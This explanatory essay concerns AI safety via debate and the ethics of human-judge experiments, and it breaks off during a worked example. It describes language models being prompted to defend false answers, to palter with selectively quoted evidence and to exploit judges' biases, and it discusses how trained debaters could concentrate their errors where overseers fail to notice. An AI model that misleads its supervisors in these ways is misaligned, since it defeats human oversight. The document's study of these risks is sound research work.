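# The ethics of deceiving human judges in adversarial debate experiments

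## Why judge experiments show people false arguments

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The developer then trains the systems on those verdicts. Whether this training makes the systems honest or only persuasive depends on how well people judge, so AI safety researchers show people debates and count how often they pick the right answer. In the usual design, one debater defends an answer that the researchers know is false. In an adversarial judge test, the researchers also choose or tune the false arguments to mislead the judges, which puts them in the odd position of trying to get the people they recruited to make a mistake.

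Developers need something like debate because of how they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters compare or score a model's outputs, and the developer trains the model to produce outputs the raters prefer. If the raters cannot tell a true answer from one that only sounds true, the training rewards answers for sounding true. The general problem, which researchers call scalable oversight, is how to give correct feedback to a system whose work its supervisors cannot check unaided.

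### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game between two debaters. Both see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters answering the question of where to go on vacation. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose it. The first debater then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, which makes Alaska look right. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The game ends when one side can't say anything more that would change the judge's mind. The judge never hears about the beaches or the price of the flight. But if both debaters are strong and each has picked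 its best moves, the one line of argument they followed is evidence about all the lines they left out.

The hypothesis behind the proposal is that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, a debater who plays as well as possible tells the truth, as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources they demand. Replace the human with a fast program H that takes a question q and the statements about it and returns a verdict. In a debate of two statements, the first debater wins if

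$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q, x, y) = 1,$$

that is, if some opening statement x survives every possible reply y. Longer debates add further alternations, and with enough of them a fast judge can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which as far as anyone knows is much larger than what the judge could settle alone. Suppose a debater lies about how many primes lie below some enormous number. It must then also be lying about the count in one half of the range. The opponent says which half, the liar has to commit to counts for the two quarters, and so on down to a single number, which the judge tests.

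The construction depends on H judging that last step correctly, as a program that tests primes does. People may get it wrong, and Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. They leave open whether their hypothesis holds for human judges, to be tested by experiment.

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) describe debate as an amplifier. It helps a biased judge reach better verdicts than she would alone if she is willing to adjust when someone exposes the bias, but if she is happy to have the bias confirmed, the debaters learn to reinforce it. Irving and Askell suspect that debate works only when the judge's ability is above some threshold. They say that this is intuition, and that it is unclear whether people are above the threshold.

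### Consultancy

Judge accuracy in a debate means little without a baseline. The usual baseline is consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* as a worst-case version of RLHF. The judge talks with a single adviser, who has a 50% chance of having to argue for the wrong answer and faces no opponent.

Their questions concerned science-fiction stories that the judges had not read, and debaters and advisers could back their claims with short verified quotations. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The sample was small (19 people served as both debaters and judges, six of them from the research team), and the consultancy condition began only partway through. In 46% of the debate errors, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, a problem that more skill would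 fix. But in 52% of the consultancy errors, the dishonest adviser had obscured the evidence, which skilled advisers do more effectively. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the same pattern in earlier work that used language models as advisers, where judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate.

A participant in consultancy has an even chance of being assigned an adviser whose task is to convince them of a falsehood, with no one arguing the other side. Researchers include this condition only as a baseline for debate, but it is harder on the participant than debate is.

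### What a judge experiment has to contain

Irving and Askell list nine things they want from an experimental task, and two of them create most of the ethical difficulty. The researchers must know the true answer independently of the debate so that they can score the judge. The false answer must also be plausible, because researchers learn nothing about the judge's ability when an honest debater beats an absurd claim. To meet both requirements, researchers have to recruit people who might believe an answer the researchers know is false.

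Other items on the list also make it harder for judges to detect false arguments. The debaters should know more than the judge, so the judge cannot simply look things up. There should also be no "tells", such as tone of voice or the extra time a person needs to invent a lie. Michael and colleagues hid each debater's speech until both were in, because the dishonest debater often took longer. Hiding the delay is good experimental design, but it also removes a cue that people use to protect themselves.

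The original debate proposal does not require anyone to lie. Both debaters may defend the same answer, ideally the true one. Experimenters, however, assign one side to defend a false answer. Irving and colleagues give two reasons for this. The first is that human debaters might be honest simply because they are inclined to be. The second is that if the honest side beats *any* liar, then honesty is the best strategy, and a system trained to play well would become honest.

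Testing whether honesty can beat any liar requires skilled liars. Irving and Askell point out that an experiment with randomly chosen debaters might find that honesty wins and miss the fact that more practised debaters would learn to lie successfully. In one of their informal trials, on a question in theoretical computer science, the lay judge chose the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes later human studies at OpenAI in which dishonest debaters could win through ambiguous language or obfuscated arguments, whose flaws are very hard to find. Irving and Askell worry mainly that experiments will approve a scheme that does not work, which is the error that weak liars produce.

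They suggested that people play the debaters, because AI systems could not then hold a serious debate in natural language. Language models now write the arguments, and researchers can select the ones that sway judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, generated debates about detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a weakness in human judgement, for instance by adding needless jargon or a logical fallacy. They kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six language models towards the rewritten side and moved none away. Then 369 people each judged one debate. The rewritten side accused the culprit as often as it accused an innocent suspect, and the rewriting shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). None of the four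 techniques had a statistically significant effect by itself. The researchers tried only two versions of each manipulation and screened them on models instead of people, so a determined debater could probably shift verdicts by considerably more than 8.6 points.

Evidence suggests that models are a poor substitute for human judges in these experiments. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both people and models on debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. Among people judging alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. The models' results were mixed, and for one small model, Gemma-3-4B, accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. If debate can help people and hurt a model, the model's mistakes are a poor guide to the mistakes people will make.

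### Average case and worst case

Suppose a judge decides 1,000 debates and gets 50 wrong, an error rate of 5%. Ten of the 1,000 debates rely on the same trick, such as a misleading use of percentages, and the judge gets all ten wrong even after hearing the best rebuttal. The 5% is the average case, meaning how often the judge errs over a sample of arguments. The worst case is how often the judge errs on the most misleading argument an opponent could find, which is 100% in this example.

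A debater in training is rewarded for winning, so once it finds a trick that reliably fools the judge, training reinforces using it wherever the question allows. If the trick fits half of all questions, the judge's error rate rises from 5% to about 52%. A smaller experiment might not reveal this. If one debate in a hundred uses the trick, a random sample of 100 debates has about a 37% chance of missing it, and a single instance would look like any other mistake.

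Irving and colleagues found something similar in an experiment that involved no people. Two programs argued over which digit a handwritten image showed, taking turns to reveal single pixels to an image classifier that acted as judge. With six randomly chosen pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time, and its errors were spread widely across the digits. With debaters choosing the pixels, it was right 88.9% of the time, but the lies that still worked clustered on two digits. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9.

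Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, supposes that people answer wrongly on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from a distribution μ. If μ is the distribution of questions people normally receive, this bound does not ensure safety, because trained debaters may steer towards strange questions that fall mostly within that small fraction. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI systems carry out safety research, optimisation pressure concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

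*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) formalizes the distinction. Let τ be the distance between a debate's outcome and the true answer. A debate promotes truth *in expectation*, up to ε, if the average of τ over states of the world and optimal debaters' dialogues is at most ε. It promotes truth *in the worst case* if τ is at most ε in every state of the world and every such dialogue. If τ is 0 for a right verdict and 1 for a wrong one, a debate that reaches the wrong verdict 5% of the time meets the first condition at ε = 0.05 but fails the second at every ε below 1. Even the first condition concerns dialogues between optimal debaters, which a sample of arguments from an ordinary experiment can't provide.

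*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a structured argument, called a safety case, that a system is safe in settings where a few bad outputs cannot do much damage. The argument needs only a limit on the overall share of mistakes, but it still depends on the assumption that human judges are reliable enough on the questions that reach them in the debates. Checking that assumption requires showing people the arguments that trained opponents would make.

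### The person who judges

The reasoning so far implies that researchers should find the most misleading argument they can and try it on people. Three ordinary safeguards for research on people keep them from doing this casually. Informed consent means that participants agree to take part after learning what the study involves, what its risks are, and that they may stop. An ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, reviews such research. In a debriefing after the study, researchers tell participants what was hidden or false and correct any false beliefs they may have formed. Carro and colleagues, for instance, had approval from the University of Buenos Aires ethics committee and informed consent from all participants. Michael and colleagues showed everyone the correct answer as soon as a debate ended. They did this to help judges improve, but it also served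 part of the purpose of a debriefing.

These safeguards protect participants from coming away with false beliefs and from being used in ways they never agreed to. How much is at stake depends on the subject. A mistake about the plot of a science-fiction story harms nobody. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an experiment on factual claims about COVID-19, in which some judges understood a dangerous disease less well after consultancy than before it. Among judges who began with mainstream views, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after consultancy, and from 65.5% to 52.6% when the adviser argued against what they already believed.

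Participants also have an interest in a valid result, as does everyone who may one day depend on a system trained through debate. If researchers weaken the false arguments, or tell judges which ones to distrust, the judges will do well and debate will look safer than it is. This raises the question of how far researchers can test judges without wronging them.

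## Who deceives whom in a judge experiment

Whether researchers wrong a judge depends partly on who misled her and about what. A debater may tell her something false about the question under debate, or the researchers may mislead her about the study, such as who the debaters are or how often they lie. Both are deception in the ordinary sense. She can accept the debater's lies in advance by agreeing to the rules of the debate, but she can't accept a lie about the rules that way, because she doesn't know what she is agreeing to. The term "experimenter deception" covers only false or misleading statements that researchers make about the study.

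### One consultation, taken apart

In one story that Michael and colleagues used, a Russian agent named Pashkov sells small arms to two Cuban agents. Judges who had not read the story had to say why he sold them. The correct answer was that Pashkov wanted a scapegoat for his own plans, and the wrong answer was that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans.

In a consultancy on this question, the adviser had to defend the wrong answer. The adviser claimed that Pashkov sold the weapons so the Cubans could fight the United States, quoting in support a real line in which Pashkov says his side favours any disturbance near the United States. The judge did not reach the correct answer. In a debate on the same question, the opposing debater quoted a later passage in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car to incriminate them. The judge's confidence in the correct answer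 rose from 30% to 99%.

The adviser's claim about Pashkov's motive was false. The quotation was genuine, but it supported the claim only because the judge hadn't seen the rest of the story. Using true statements to create a false impression is usually called paltering.

Paltering is common in these experiments because the software marks every quotation that matches the story word for word. The judge would notice an invented quotation, so a dishonest debater has to mislead by choosing which real ones to show. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a similar experiment with language models as the debaters and advisers, then read the transcript behind every wrong verdict by a human judge. In 74% of the consultancy errors, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of an adviser defending the wrong answer. Often the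 adviser quoted passages that made its answer plausible and avoided those that would have refuted it. A judge who asked for contrary evidence and got none couldn't tell whether the adviser was hiding it or none existed.

A misleading selection of true statements may be worse for the judge than an outright lie. Researchers can correct a lie afterwards by telling her it was false, but to correct a misleading selection, they have to show her what the adviser left out.

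### Whose word the judge relies on

When the debater is a language model, the researchers share in deceiving the judge, because they alone decide that she will hear a falsehood, and they write the instructions that make the model argue for it. Models often need extra instructions to keep defending a false answer. Michael and colleagues forbade GPT-4 to concede its answer. Khan and colleagues found that models defending the wrong answer often gave in, and revised their prompts to make this rarer. Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to one general line of reasoning, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have moved towards the same position.

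Writing a lie is different from telling one. A novelist who invents a lying character doesn't lie to the reader, because the novelist doesn't vouch for what the character says. Researchers are in much the same position when they tell the judge that a debater may be defending a false answer, because the judge then has no reason to treat the debater's claims as the researchers' own.

Who deceives the judge depends on whose word she relies on when she believes a falsehood. The researchers do vouch for the marked quotations. If they marked a forged quotation as genuine, they would be deceiving her themselves, even though the forgery appeared in the debater's speech.

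Experiments that assign answers to debaters differ from debate as a training method. In the game Irving and colleagues proposed, the debaters choose their own answers, so a developer who used it for training could honestly tell the judges that nobody had ordered the debaters to lie. An experimenter who assigns false answers can't honestly tell the judges that, and shouldn't let them assume it.

### The comparison with bluffing

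A debater whom judges have been told may deceive them resembles a poker player who bluffs. The other players have no complaint, because they sat down knowing that the rules allow bluffing. An experimenter who deceives the judges is more like a dealer who cheats by marking the cards or telling a newcomer that bluffing is forbidden.

The comparison fits the experiment by Michael and colleagues unusually well, because the participants took turns as debater and judge and so knew from experience what a dishonest adviser does. They also met regularly to discuss sessions that had gone wrong. In these meetings, judges learned to press for more evidence and to confront the adviser with the opposite reading of the story, while dishonest advisers learned that they could deny that contrary evidence existed, or act cooperative when the judge grew suspicious.

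For all this preparation, dishonest human advisers still fooled the judges 40% of the time. Knowing that someone may be lying doesn't tell the judge which claims are lies. Suppose an adviser makes a convincing case. Let *h* be the probability that an adviser defending the correct answer could make a case that convincing, and *d* the same probability for an adviser defending the wrong answer. If half of all advisers defend the correct answer, the probability that this one does is

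$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{convincing case}) = \frac{h}{h+d}.$$

When *h* is 0.8 and *d* is 0.6, the judge should be 57% confident in the adviser's answer. If the liars are as convincing as the honest advisers, she should stay at 50%, because she has learned nothing from the conversation. Announcing the odds keeps her from trusting the adviser too much, but it doesn't help her tell honest advisers from dishonest ones.

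Michael and colleagues scored judges by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time they extended the session. A judge could opt out by saying 50% at the outset and leaving, which would score −1. The average score was −0.89 in debates between people but −1.24 in consultancies with a human adviser, so the average judge would have done better to opt out of the consultancy. The penalty for longer sessions explains most of that shortfall. But judges in these consultancies also tended to be overconfident, whereas in human debates they tended to be underconfident except when they were nearly certain.

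The bluffing comparison explains how a judge can consent to a debater's lies, but it doesn't show that the lies are harmless. It is weakest when the debate concerns the real world, because the judge can leave with false beliefs about a subject such as medicine, which a bluff in a card game doesn't cause. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports a COVID-19 experiment that included 140 consultancies in which the judge began with the correct answer and the adviser argued against it. Only 49.3% of these judges still gave the correct answer at the end. Among judges with mainstream views about the disease, the figure was 39.5%.

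The falsehood can also be broader than the question under debate. Under a rule set by Carro and colleagues, a debater with a false claim about, say, American policy on supersonic aircraft had to argue as if such aircraft had never existed. The team also tested whether a debate on one claim improved judges' answers about a related one. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which the team presents as evidence that the benefit carries over, but with a p-value of 1.0 the difference may well be chance. The experiment therefore can't show whether a false belief would spread the same way.

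### What researchers say about the study

The formula also shows how much harm a false statement about the odds can do. Suppose that half of the advisers are dishonest, but the researchers tell the judge that 90% are honest. With the same values of *h* and *d*, she would now calculate

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.8}{0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.6} \approx 0.92.$$

The judge's confidence rises from 57% to 92%, although the adviser's argument is the same. Her reasoning is sound, and the error comes entirely from the people running the study. Not telling participants the odds can have a similar effect, since a participant who isn't told about liars will probably assume that an adviser in a university study is trying to help.

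An experiment outside the debate literature came close to this. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, asked 1,192 people to rate the truth of 20 news headlines or trivia statements. After each rating, participants saw feedback from an AI system and could revise their answer. Half of the feedback was deceptive. Some participants saw only a verdict of true or false, while others also saw a reason for it. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than either honest explanations or false verdicts without explanations did. Neither a reflective style of thinking nor distrust of AI reliably protected participants, though participants were less inclined to believe an explanation that didn't logically support its conclusion.

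The opening notice described an MIT research project that would ask about participants' "attitudes towards information and AI systems". It did not warn of deceptive feedback. Every statement in it was apparently true, so the researchers did not lie outright about the study. But they seem to have paltered, because they knew when they wrote the notice that it gave participants little reason to suspect that half of the AI's feedback would be deceptive.

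Participants learned the truth at the end, including that some of the feedback was "simply deceptive". The disclosure, as printed in the paper, does not identify which feedback was deceptive. A participant who had changed her mind about several headlines would know that some of the changes were probably mistakes, but not which ones.

One of the paper's sample items also appears to have its labels reversed. The researchers list it as true that a plane's black box is black. The explanation they label deceptive is that the box is bright orange to make it easier to see after a crash. Flight recorders are bright orange, so if participants saw the item in this form, the explanation labeled honest misled them. Misleading them by mistake isn't deception, but it still leaves them with a false belief, which researchers can correct only if they notice the error.

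Even a well-meant description of a debate can be inaccurate. If Michael and colleagues had told judges that one of the two debaters was telling the truth, that would sometimes have been false. At least one debater defending the correct answer lied, thinking it would help. Debaters also rated the official answer as arguable or wrong about 13% of the time. The team avoided this problem by asking judges which answer the question's author had marked as correct, and by explaining to everyone how the questions were created.

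Researchers can also reveal, withhold or lie about whether a debater is a person or a machine. Michael and colleagues hid participants' names until each session was over. But their judges shared tricks for exposing AI debaters, such as asking for a summary of the whole story, which suggests that they usually knew when they faced one. Knowing this helped them at the time. Judges advised by GPT-4 were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one, perhaps because it lied so badly.

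That result is from 2023 and is now out of date. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, had crowdworkers compare excerpts from political debates, and all nine language-model set-ups ranked above all 13 human debaters for persuasiveness. The humans were competitive with the models when a program decided the winners by formal rules of argument. The crowdworkers judged persuasiveness, not truth, but the result suggests that a judge would now have a different reason to want to know that her adviser is a machine.

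Researchers who run adversarial judge tests have one more fact to disclose, which is how they chose the arguments. Khan and colleagues generated up to 16 versions of an argument and had a language model pick the most persuasive. A judge may know that a debater could be wrong without knowing that its argument was selected for persuasiveness. Her consent covers ordinary bluffing, but it is less clear whether it covers the most persuasive of 16 bluffs, or of 10,000. Telling her about the selection would make her consent better informed, but it might also make her more suspicious than the supervisors whose judgement the experiment is meant to measure.

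### People who have to lie

Human debaters are participants too, and some of them have to lie as part of the study. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, New York University employed all the participants, 12 of whom were undergraduates on its debate team. One of the researchers' three leaderboards ranked participants on how well they argued for wrong answers, so the students were competing to mislead one another.

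Nobody deceived these debaters about their role, and competitive debaters are used to defending positions they don't hold. The ethical difficulty is whether they could comfortably refuse. A student who dislikes misleading a colleague has to weigh that against a paid job and the wishes of the people running the project. Arguing the dishonest side is also uncomfortable when the debater will meet the judge at the next feedback session, although this was probably easier because everyone took both sides.

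Robinson and colleagues recruited 13 computer science undergraduates to debate government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The students agreed to argue from both left-wing and right-wing positions, under a process with ethical approval. As the students tried to persuade others, the researchers did not tell them whether an opponent was a person or a language model, revealing this only after the workshop. Agreeing to defend a view one rejects doesn't include agreeing not to be told what the opponent is, so each needs separate consent.

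Using language models as debaters spares people from having to lie. It also makes the researchers solely responsible for the false arguments, because there is no longer a student debater who could object to making them.

### What the debate experiments disclosed

The table compares the main debate experiments, with the study by Danry and colleagues for contrast. The first row covers two experiments that Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, as Michael and colleagues describe them. The accuracy figures from before 2025 come from older models or human debaters and are mainly of historical interest, but later experiments use much of the same design. The last column lists only established facts, so a gap there doesn't mean a study lacked a disclosure or an ethics review.

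| Experiment | Design | Main result | Disclosure and ethics review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, 2022 | People wrote one or two turns of debate about a story, which judges could skim for 90 seconds | Debate did not significantly improve accuracy | — |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | 19 university employees took turns as debater and judge, on stories the judge had not read | Judges right in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies | Before: how the questions came about. After: the correct answer, at once. Ethics review: not reported |
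| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Language models argued about unread stories before 21 judges, selected from 30 | Judges right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies | Feedback during initial training and none afterwards |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 2025 | GPT-4o argued about COVID-19 claims before 68 judges, half of them sceptics | Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy | The paper has an appendix on its IRB review |
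| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 argued about science and technology; each participant judged one debate | Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate; consultancy brought no improvement | Informed consent and approval from a university ethics committee |
| Danry and colleagues, 2024 | 1,192 people rated statements before and after AI feedback, half of it deceptive | Deceptive explanations persuaded more than honest ones | Before: no warning in the opening notice. After: general disclosure. MIT's committee classed the study as exempt |

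The COVID-19 team also ran debates about climate claims, but only language models judged those debates, so no person risked being misled.

Researchers have so far decided whether to tell judges the correct answer more for methodological reasons than ethical ones. Michael and colleagues revealed it immediately to help judges improve, while Khan and colleagues gave no feedback during the four-week test phase because they wanted to limit learning. That delay matters little when the subject is a science-fiction story, but the same schedule in an experiment on COVID-19 would leave some participants with a false belief about the disease throughout data collection.

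Carro and colleagues avoided this conflict by having each person judge a single debate. They chose this design to keep one debate from influencing the next, but it also lets researchers safely tell each judge the truth without waiting for other sessions to finish, and it exposes her to only one set of false arguments.

### From least to most experimenter deception

In the most honest experiments, judges know that a debater may be defending a false answer, how likely this is, and whether the debater is a person or a machine. Debaters can then lie freely without the researchers deceiving anyone. The work by Michael and colleagues comes closest to this, since the judges had themselves argued for false answers as debaters.

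In the next group of experiments, researchers withhold a fact and tell participants that they are doing so. For example, they might tell a judge that her adviser could be a person or a language model and that she will find out which afterwards. She lacks this information but has no false belief about the study. Robinson and colleagues' debates belong in this group if the students understood that they might face either kind of opponent.

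Silent omission goes further. Researchers tell participants nothing false, but leave out something that would change how much the participants trust the arguments. The experiment by Danry and colleagues is an example. Psychologists' ethics codes and economists' conventions differ on how much silent omission is acceptable.

The most extreme deceptions are false statements about the study, such as overstating the odds that a debater is honest, presenting a machine as a person, or inventing a purpose for the study. The worst of these undermine something the judge relies on to protect herself, for example by marking a forged quotation as genuine.

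An experiment's place in this order depends on what the researchers tell the judge, and hardly at all on what the debaters say. Two experiments could produce the same transcript, lies included, and belong at opposite ends.

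## What psychology's ethics codes and research law require

Psychologists have misled participants about their studies for decades, and their profession permits it on certain conditions. Some conditions restrict what researchers may say or leave out about a study, and others protect participants from harm, no matter who told them the falsehood. Telling judges that an adviser may be lying satisfies most of the rules on deception, but the judges can still leave with a false belief, and the rules on harm apply to that too.

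### Milgram, Baumrind and Kelman

Much of the modern argument began with an experiment on obedience. In 1961 and 1962 Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, recruited men for what he described as a study of memory and learning. Each man was told to give another man, the "learner", an electric shock for every wrong answer and to raise the voltage each time. The learner was working for Milgram, and the shocks were fake. In the version Milgram published in 1963, 26 of the 40 participants continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts. Many sweated, trembled and stammered, and three had uncontrollable seizures.

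Diana Baumrind, a developmental psychologist, attacked the experiment the following year. She argued that volunteers trust the experimenter to treat them decently, and that exploiting this trust may leave them thinking less of themselves and less able to trust authority later. She doubted that a friendly explanation afterwards could undo this. Milgram replied that he hadn't expected so much distress. In a follow-up questionnaire, 84% of participants said they were glad to have taken part and about 1% were sorry, and a psychiatrist who interviewed 40 of them a year later found no sign of harm. Milgram also suspected that Baumrind objected as much to the experiment's results as to how he ran it.

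The questionnaire is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who went through a distressing experiment for science has a reason to believe it was worthwhile. Gina Perry, a psychologist who examined Milgram's archive decades later, also found that many participants went home without learning that the shocks were fake.

In "Human Use of Human Subjects" (1967), the social psychologist Herbert Kelman was less troubled by a few dramatic experiments than by his colleagues' habit of deceiving people without checking whether they needed to. He thought this habit taught researchers to treat participants as objects to manipulate. He also thought it damaged the research, since people who expect a trick try to work out what the experimenter is after. Kelman wanted researchers to justify each deception, undo its effects and develop methods that didn't need it, such as role-playing.

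He objected particularly to "second-order deception", in which the experimenter appears to tell the participant about the deception but is still deceiving him. A judge experiment with falsified odds would be a clear case. The researchers give the judge a reason to trust them by warning her that her adviser may be lying, but the warning itself is misleading.

### The American Psychological Association's standards

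The American Psychological Association (APA), the main professional body for US psychologists, now has similar requirements for its members. Its *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) covers deception in Standard 8.07 and debriefing in Standard 8.08. *Research Ethics*, a textbook chapter from Texas State University, reprints both standards.

Under 8.07(a), psychologists may use deception only if the study's likely scientific, educational or applied value justifies it and no effective method without deception is feasible. The code gives no scale for measuring value, so researchers who believe their work may help prevent a disaster will find the value requirement easy to satisfy. The requirement about alternatives is stricter. A judge experiment nearly always has an obvious alternative, which is to tell the judges that the adviser may argue for a false answer. Researchers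 who want to hide this would need empirical evidence that the warning changes judges' behaviour so much that the experiment no longer answers the question.

Standard 8.07(b) prohibits psychologists from deceiving people about research that the psychologists can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress, however valuable the results. This rules out a repeat of Milgram's experiment, but it offers little protection against false beliefs, because these often cause no distress, as when an adviser wrongly reassures someone about a medicine.

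Under 8.07(c), psychologists must explain the deception as early as is feasible, preferably when the person's participation ends and no later than the end of data collection. They must also let participants withdraw their data, which gives people who couldn't give informed consent beforehand some say afterwards. In an anonymous online study, the researchers may be unable to find a participant's data once she has closed the page, so they have to offer withdrawal before she leaves. Withdrawing her data doesn't remove any belief she picked up.

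Standard 8.08(a) requires psychologists to give participants a prompt opportunity to learn about the nature, results and conclusions of the research, and to take reasonable steps to correct any misconceptions they know participants may have. The wording does not limit this duty to misconceptions that the researchers caused by lying. If a judge believes a debater's false claim, the researchers know it, because they recorded her verdict. So even if telling judges about the adversary takes an experiment outside Standard 8.07, the researchers must still take reasonable steps to correct the judge's mistake under 8.08(a).

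Because the duty is to make a reasonable effort, a psychologist who shows every judge the correct answer has probably complied, even if some judges go on believing the wrong one. Standard 8.08(b) also lets psychologists delay or withhold information for scientific or humane reasons if they take reasonable measures to reduce the risk of harm. Under 8.08(c), psychologists who learn that their procedures have harmed someone must take reasonable steps to minimise the harm.

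The APA is revising the code but does not appear to have adopted a new version. Public comment ended in March 2025, and *Ethics Committee Presents*, the programme for the APA's August 2026 convention, still refers to a "current draft".

The APA's code does not define deception, so it is unclear whether withholding information counts. The British Psychological Society's *Code of Human Research Ethics* distinguishes withholding some details of a hypothesis from deliberately giving participants false information about a study's purpose. It treats false information as more serious when it makes the study sound more harmless than it is. British psychologists must also predict how participants will react to the truth, and the deception is inappropriate if participants are likely to object or to be uncomfortable or angry.

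The British test would rule out some studies that the American standards might allow, since people can be angry about a deception that caused them no severe distress. But it requires researchers to guess how participants will feel. Milgram's questionnaire also suggests that participants may approve of an experiment in which they were treated badly, so the test is better at identifying deceptions that people resent than ones that harm them.

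### The Common Rule

American universities also work under the Common Rule, a federal regulation on research with people. The government revised it in January 2017 and amended it twice in 2018. The most recent update, published in October 2024, made no substantive changes (US Department of Health and Human Services [HHS], 2024).

The regulation depends heavily on the idea of minimal risk. A study poses minimal risk if the probability and magnitude of the harm or discomfort that researchers anticipate are no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological tests. An ethics board may let researchers alter the consent process, or skip consent, only if the study stays within this limit. HHS's *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) sets out the conditions, all of which must hold:

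- The research involves no more than minimal risk.
- The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the change to consent.
- If they use identifiable private information or biological samples, they could not practicably do the research with unidentifiable ones.
- The change will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare.
- Whenever appropriate, participants receive further relevant information afterwards.

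Unlike the APA's standard on deception, this list has no criterion for scientific value. A study that poses more than minimal risk can't be exempted from consent because it is important. Researchers can still run it, but they have to tell participants what they are agreeing to.

Some studies are exempt from most of the regulation. The exemption that best fits judge experiments, 45 CFR 46.104(d)(3), covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance to take part. Researchers must also protect the data, for instance by recording answers so that nobody can readily identify the participants. Oregon State University's *Benign Behavioral Interventions* reproduces the definition, which requires an intervention to be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive, and unlikely to have a significant adverse lasting impact. The investigator must also have no reason to think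 that participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. The regulation's examples include playing an online game and solving puzzles under different noise conditions, and reading a debate about a short story is not very different.

SACHRP, a federal advisory committee, explained in its *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017) that review by an ethics board would add little protection in such studies, because the risk is low and the participants' prior agreement respects their autonomy.

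The exemption also provides a legal basis for authorised deception, in which participants agree beforehand to be misled without being told how. If researchers deceive participants about the nature or purposes of the research, the study is exempt only if each participant has authorised the deception. Under the Social Security Administration's version of the regulation, the participant must know that she "will be unaware of or misled regarding the nature or purposes of the research".

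In an example from guidance that UC Santa Barbara distributes, researchers randomly assign customers to one of two common tipping policies and then survey them anonymously. The customers know that they are in a study and that it involves deception, but they learn the remaining details only at the end.

This clause concerns deception about the research, not a debater's lies, so an experiment that tells judges about the adversary doesn't need authorised deception. Researchers would need it to conceal the odds that the adviser was lying, or to disguise the experiment as something other than a test of judges.

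Agreeing to unspecified deception is still a weak form of consent, and some universities add limits. Under UNC Charlotte's *Exemption Category 3 Guidance* (2023), the withheld information must be unlikely to meaningfully affect people's willingness to take part, and researchers may not mislead them about anything substantively upsetting. The first limit matters for adversarial judge tests. If many people would refuse to talk to an adviser whose arguments researchers had selected for how well they mislead, researchers couldn't hide the selection and still claim the exemption under this guidance.

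### The same experiment with a medicine and with a story

To see how these tests work together, suppose researchers recruit 1,000 adults online to talk to an AI adviser for ten minutes. The question is whether people who take tablets for high blood pressure can safely stop, without seeing a doctor, once their readings are normal. They generally shouldn't, because the tablets may be what keeps the readings normal. Half the participants get an adviser that argues that stopping is safe. The researchers tell participants these odds at the start, record each verdict, and then show everyone the correct answer with an explanation.

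The researchers have deceived nobody about the study, so the requirements in 8.07(a) on value and alternatives hardly apply. The ban on deceiving people about severely distressing research doesn't apply either, and the false claim is soothing anyway. Participants learn the truth as soon as they finish, well before the deadline in 8.07(c). If the researchers also let participants withdraw their data, they satisfy every part of the standard on deception.

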